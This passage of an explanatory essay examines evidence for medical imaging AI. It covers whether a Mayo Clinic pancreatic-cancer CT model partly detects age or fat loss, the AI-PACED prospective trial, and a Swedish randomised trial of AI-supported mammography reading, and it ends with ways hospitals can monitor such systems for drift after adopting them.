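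The system might partly be detecting an older pancreas. BMJ Group's *Offers potential to shift diagnosis to early stage, treatable disease, say researchers* reports that the researchers matched the groups by age, sex and scan date, but it also gives average ages of 69 for the cancer patients and 64 for the others. If ages in each group followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years, ranking people by age alone would give an AUC of about 0.64. The system gave the same answer for 90–92% of patients when they had another scan months apart, and BMJ Group presents this as evidence that the changes reliably indicate later disease. But an older pancreas would also look much the same on both scans.

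Another Mayo Clinic study examined changes that people can measure, the loss of fat and muscle. Medical Insider (2026) reports that researchers compared CT scans of 1,825 people with pancreatic cancer and 3,650 without it, and found that those with cancer had lost fat faster in the three years before diagnosis. Marked muscle loss came mostly in the final year. These changes did not predict cancer accurately enough to be used alone. Researchers could test whether REDMOD adds anything to the measurement of fat loss by checking whether it still predicts cancer among people who have lost equal amounts of fat.

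Physically different tests could also help. Tatjana Crnogorac-Jurcevic, who is developing urine tests for early pancreatic cancer, told Live Science, in *New AI model spots pancreatic cancer up to 3 years earlier*, that urine tests and the AI model would probably complement each other. If a urine test and the CT texture identified the same people before any tumour was visible, this would be the kind of agreement Hacking had in mind, and a quirk of CT scanning would be unlikely to explain it.

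### Whether earlier warnings help patients

An accurate warning is useful only if doctors can act on it. If no tumour is visible, a surgeon does not know where to take a sample, and removing the pancreas on suspicion would cause serious harm. The Mayo Clinic has therefore started a prospective trial, AI-PACED, which follows patients forward in time instead of using old scans. According to Mayo Clinic's *AI identifies pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis, offering potential for earlier treatment*, the trial enrols people at higher risk, including those with newly diagnosed diabetes, and gives them repeated CT scans that the system helps read. The researchers will record cancers found, false alarms and what happens to the patients. They are also storing biological samples, which might help identify what the texture reflects.

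Other systems for pancreatic cancer have more evidence, but they perform a different task. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer* (2026) describes PANDA, which detects tumours on CT scans made without contrast dye. On existing scans from 20,530 consecutive patients, it gave a correct negative result for 99.9% of those without the disease. But the authors found no study of pancreatic imaging showing that such a system led to earlier diagnosis or longer survival.

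### A trial of AI in breast screening

Breast screening now has evidence of this more direct kind. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, researchers randomly assigned each woman's mammograms either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by AI. The software gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the lower-risk examinations, and two read those with the highest risk. Gommers and colleagues published the main results in *The Lancet* in January 2026:

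| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

False alarms were no more common with AI, and an earlier analysis had found that it reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%.

Cancers diagnosed between screenings matter because they include those that screening missed. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial showed, as it was designed to, that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse on this measure. The rise in the share of cancers found at screening is less decisive than it looks, because the radiologists in the AI group found more cancers. Even if that group had had as many cancers between screenings as the comparison group (93), its share would still have been 78.4%. Some of the extra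 cancers may have been dangerous and caught early, but others may have grown too slowly to ever harm the woman.

The trial assigned women to groups at random, so differences in their health, age or habits are unlikely to explain the results. It therefore provides evidence that an AUC on stored images cannot, without anyone needing to know what the software detects. Even if the software had used a shortcut, the additional cancers would have been real, because doctors confirm a suspected breast cancer by examining tissue.

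For the same reason, the trial can't show which signs the software detects. It might detect familiar signs more consistently than tired radiologists do, faint signs they would miss, or both. The trial also tested the software, radiologists and reading rules together, so it doesn't show how the software would perform alone. A hospital with different machines, less experienced radiologists or a new version of the software would be relying on a similar combination that the trial didn't test.

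### Watching a system after hospitals adopt it

London recommends approving each system for specific uses, as regulators do with drugs, and continuing to check its accuracy as conditions change. Patient outcomes are the best check, but they take time to learn. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 women a year, 80 of whom have cancer, and finds 80% of the cancers, missing 16. If a change of equipment lowers the detection rate to 70%, the hospital will miss 24, but the number could vary by about four from year to year by chance alone. The missed cancers might take two years to be discovered, and even then the hospital could not be sure that the detection rate had fallen.

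Hospitals therefore need faster signals as well. They can track the share of scans from each machine that the system flags, and compare it before and after every software update. A sudden jump would show within weeks that something had changed, though not whether the system had become less accurate. They can also scan the same plastic model of the body before and after an update and compare the scores. Knowing which feature a network uses would make these checks easier. If it depended on fine grain, for example, engineers would know to retest it whenever the hospital replaced a detector.

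In breast screening, hospitals can also send a random sample of low-risk mammograms to a second radiologist who does not know the software's score. This check restores some of the human review that the new arrangement removes, and would reveal visible cancers that the software had started ranking too low. The same check would not work for the pancreas model, because a second radiologist would probably see nothing either. If that model began to miss cancers, the hospital might learn of it only when patients fell ill, up to three years later.
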